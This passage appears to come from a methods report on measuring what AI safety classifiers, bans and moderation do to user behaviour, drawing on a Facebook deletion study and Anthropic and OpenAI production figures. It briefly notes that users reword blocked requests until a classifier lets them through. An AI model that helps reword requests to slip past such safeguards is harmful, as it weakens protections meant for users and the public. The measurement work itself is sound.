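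The embedding matters much less here than in the earlier methods because users just above and just below the threshold have the same mix of purposes and levels of persistence, even if no embedding could detect those traits. The analyst can still use an embedding to make the estimate more precise, or to check that the content of messages doesn't change abruptly at the threshold.

The score can depend on more than the message. According to an Anthropic support page, the classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 also check memory, files and search results, and the company is refining its safeguards to consider signals of an account's trustworthiness. The design still works if these signals feed into the score, but if they change the threshold instead, the analyst should measure each score's distance from the threshold that applied to that account.

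Chatbots create two further problems. First, a user can reword a blocked request until it gets through, which puts extra persistent users just below the threshold. Using only each user's first attempt reduces this. Second, some classifiers score an answer while the model is writing it. If the system stops an answer as soon as its score reaches 0.8, the log may show 0.81 for an answer that would have reached 0.99. Comparing that answer with a complete one that peaked at 0.79 would be misleading, so the design needs a score computed before the answer starts.

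The estimate applies only near the threshold. To estimate what blocking does to users whose requests score 0.99, or what would happen if the operator lowered the threshold to 0.6, an analyst would have to assume how the effect of blocking changes with the score.

### Facebook's comment classifier

The best large precedent comes from social media. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied a Facebook classifier for violence and incitement, using 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult US users posted between June and August 2022. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and deleted those above a higher one and warned their authors. Other systems and user reports could override the score, so the design was fuzzy.

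For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, then counted the user's later comments and how many of those Facebook hid or deleted. They did the same for each discussion thread. The table shows the effects of deletion alongside the averages just below the deletion threshold.

| | Average just below | Effect of deletion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
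| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments: later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| The same threads: later comments hidden or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| First-time offenders: posts and comments in 7 days | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| First-time offenders: hidden or deleted in 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |

In the shorter threads, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other participants. The researchers found no clear effect of deletion in longer threads, and no clear effect of hiding comments in threads of any length.

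Several checks support the design. Scores didn't bunch on either side of the thresholds, and the researchers found no significant effects when they repeated the analysis on behavior before the comment.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deters people from breaking rules for longer than it deters them from posting. Over 28 days, first-time offenders had 0.19 fewer comments hidden or deleted (interval 0.09 to 0.29), while the effect on posting was no longer clear. But these counts are cumulative. If the first week's effect on rule-breaking had continued unchanged, the 28-day reduction would have been about 0.47. The effect on rule-breaking therefore seems to have weakened too, although the 28-day sample was smaller and may have included different users.

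The study also compares deletion mostly with hiding, since Facebook normally hid comments just below the deletion threshold. It measures rule-breaking by what Facebook detected. A large detection bias is unlikely because the same classifier scored comments on both sides of the threshold, but users who learned to phrase threats less explicitly would appear to have stopped making them.

### Before and after a policy change

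When an operator changes a safeguard for everyone at once, the simplest estimate compares outcomes before and after the change. This assumes outcomes would otherwise have stayed the same, which is doubtful when the users and their requests keep changing.

A change in the mix of requests alone can considerably change a classifier's block rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% in a harder one. If a log contained only these two kinds of question and the share of the harder kind rose from 10% to 20%, the false alarm rate would rise from 4.0% to 6.4%.

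Kireyev recommends always adjusting for the date when logs record it. This adjustment doesn't work for a simple before-and-after comparison, because the date completely determines the treatment, so there is no overlap. The analyst needs a comparison group that the change didn't affect. Suppose harmful biology requests fall from 5% to 3% after a new biology classifier, while harmful requests in another field fall from 4% to 3%. If biology would otherwise have followed the same trend, the classifier accounts for 1 percentage point of the drop. This method, called difference-in-differences, fails if the new classifier drives users from one field to the other.

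A before-and-after comparison of Fable 5's safeguards might have little data to use. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026 and suspended it on June 12, so the "before" period for July's new cybersecurity classifier lasted about three days, and the users were early adopters. Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier on August 7, and by then flagged requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. The company adjusted the safeguards again for Fable 5.1.

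### Banned users who return

A banned account can't misuse the system again, so an analysis that follows accounts will always show that a ban is completely effective. The operator wants to know what the person does next, which this analysis doesn't measure.

Suppose an operator bans 1,000 people, 600 of whom would otherwise have misused the system again. Of the 1,000, 400 open new accounts, and 300 of those misuse it. The ban lowers the share of these people who misuse the system from 60% to 30%, but the records of the banned accounts show a drop to zero. The new accounts also distort the comparison group. If 500 of 10,000 unbanned accounts were already misusing the system, adding the 400 new accounts raises that rate from 5% to 7.7%, which makes the ban look even more effective.

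Matching accounts by payment details or phone numbers helps identify banned people who return with new accounts, but they have a reason to change both. An operator could instead introduce a new ban policy in randomly chosen regions and audit all traffic in each region, including new accounts.

Published ban counts can't show whether misuse has increased. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition reports 1.45 million for the second half, and the July 2026 edition reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection, more users or more people opening several accounts. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company also bans accounts created in unsupported locations, so the total doesn't measure misuse alone. In the first half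 of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals, but that rate is weak evidence about bans that nobody appealed.

### Production figures from developers

A shadow run scores live traffic without acting on the scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. A lightweight first classifier sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the previous generation, which would be a reduction of almost nine tenths. However, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the 0.38% as an increase in refusals and doesn't describe a randomized comparison. A table in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also gives only 0.073% for the previous generation, which would make the reduction about a third.

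A shadow run, in which the classifier runs but blocks nobody, measures how often it would block, but not how users would react to being blocked. It could still provide a check for a later threshold study. Users' behavior shouldn't jump at the planned threshold during the shadow run, and if it does, something other than blocking is responsible.

Other figures are raw rates or comparisons between versions. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 falls back to another model in under 5% of sessions, a raw rate that Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* repeats. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in the company's testing of the August classifier, but describes no randomized comparison.

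OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses in production by 65% for severe mental health symptoms and about 80% for emotional reliance. For self-harm, the estimated 65% reduction combines the effects of the new model and additional safeguards. These before-and-after estimates measure what the model wrote, not what happened to users, and OpenAI describes no randomized comparison. The conversations are also very rare, with possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages, and OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can greatly affect its figures.

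OpenAI also had clinicians grade how the new model and GPT-4o responded to difficult conversations. They found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. The clinicians assessed both models the same way, as an audit should, but OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, and the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

A later OpenAI safeguard gives ChatGPT short notes about safety concerns from a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others in internal evaluations spanning several conversations. These are not production figures.

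Randomization appears only in *SIRF* (2026), which describes an industrial content-moderation model that has run in production for several months. The model automatically escalated about 10% of the cases that an earlier filter had caught. According to the paper, it reports its randomization scheme but withholds traffic volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals, and its production results aren't meant to measure an effect size.

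None of these production figures adjusts for user context, and none estimates how a classifier or monitor changes what users do next.
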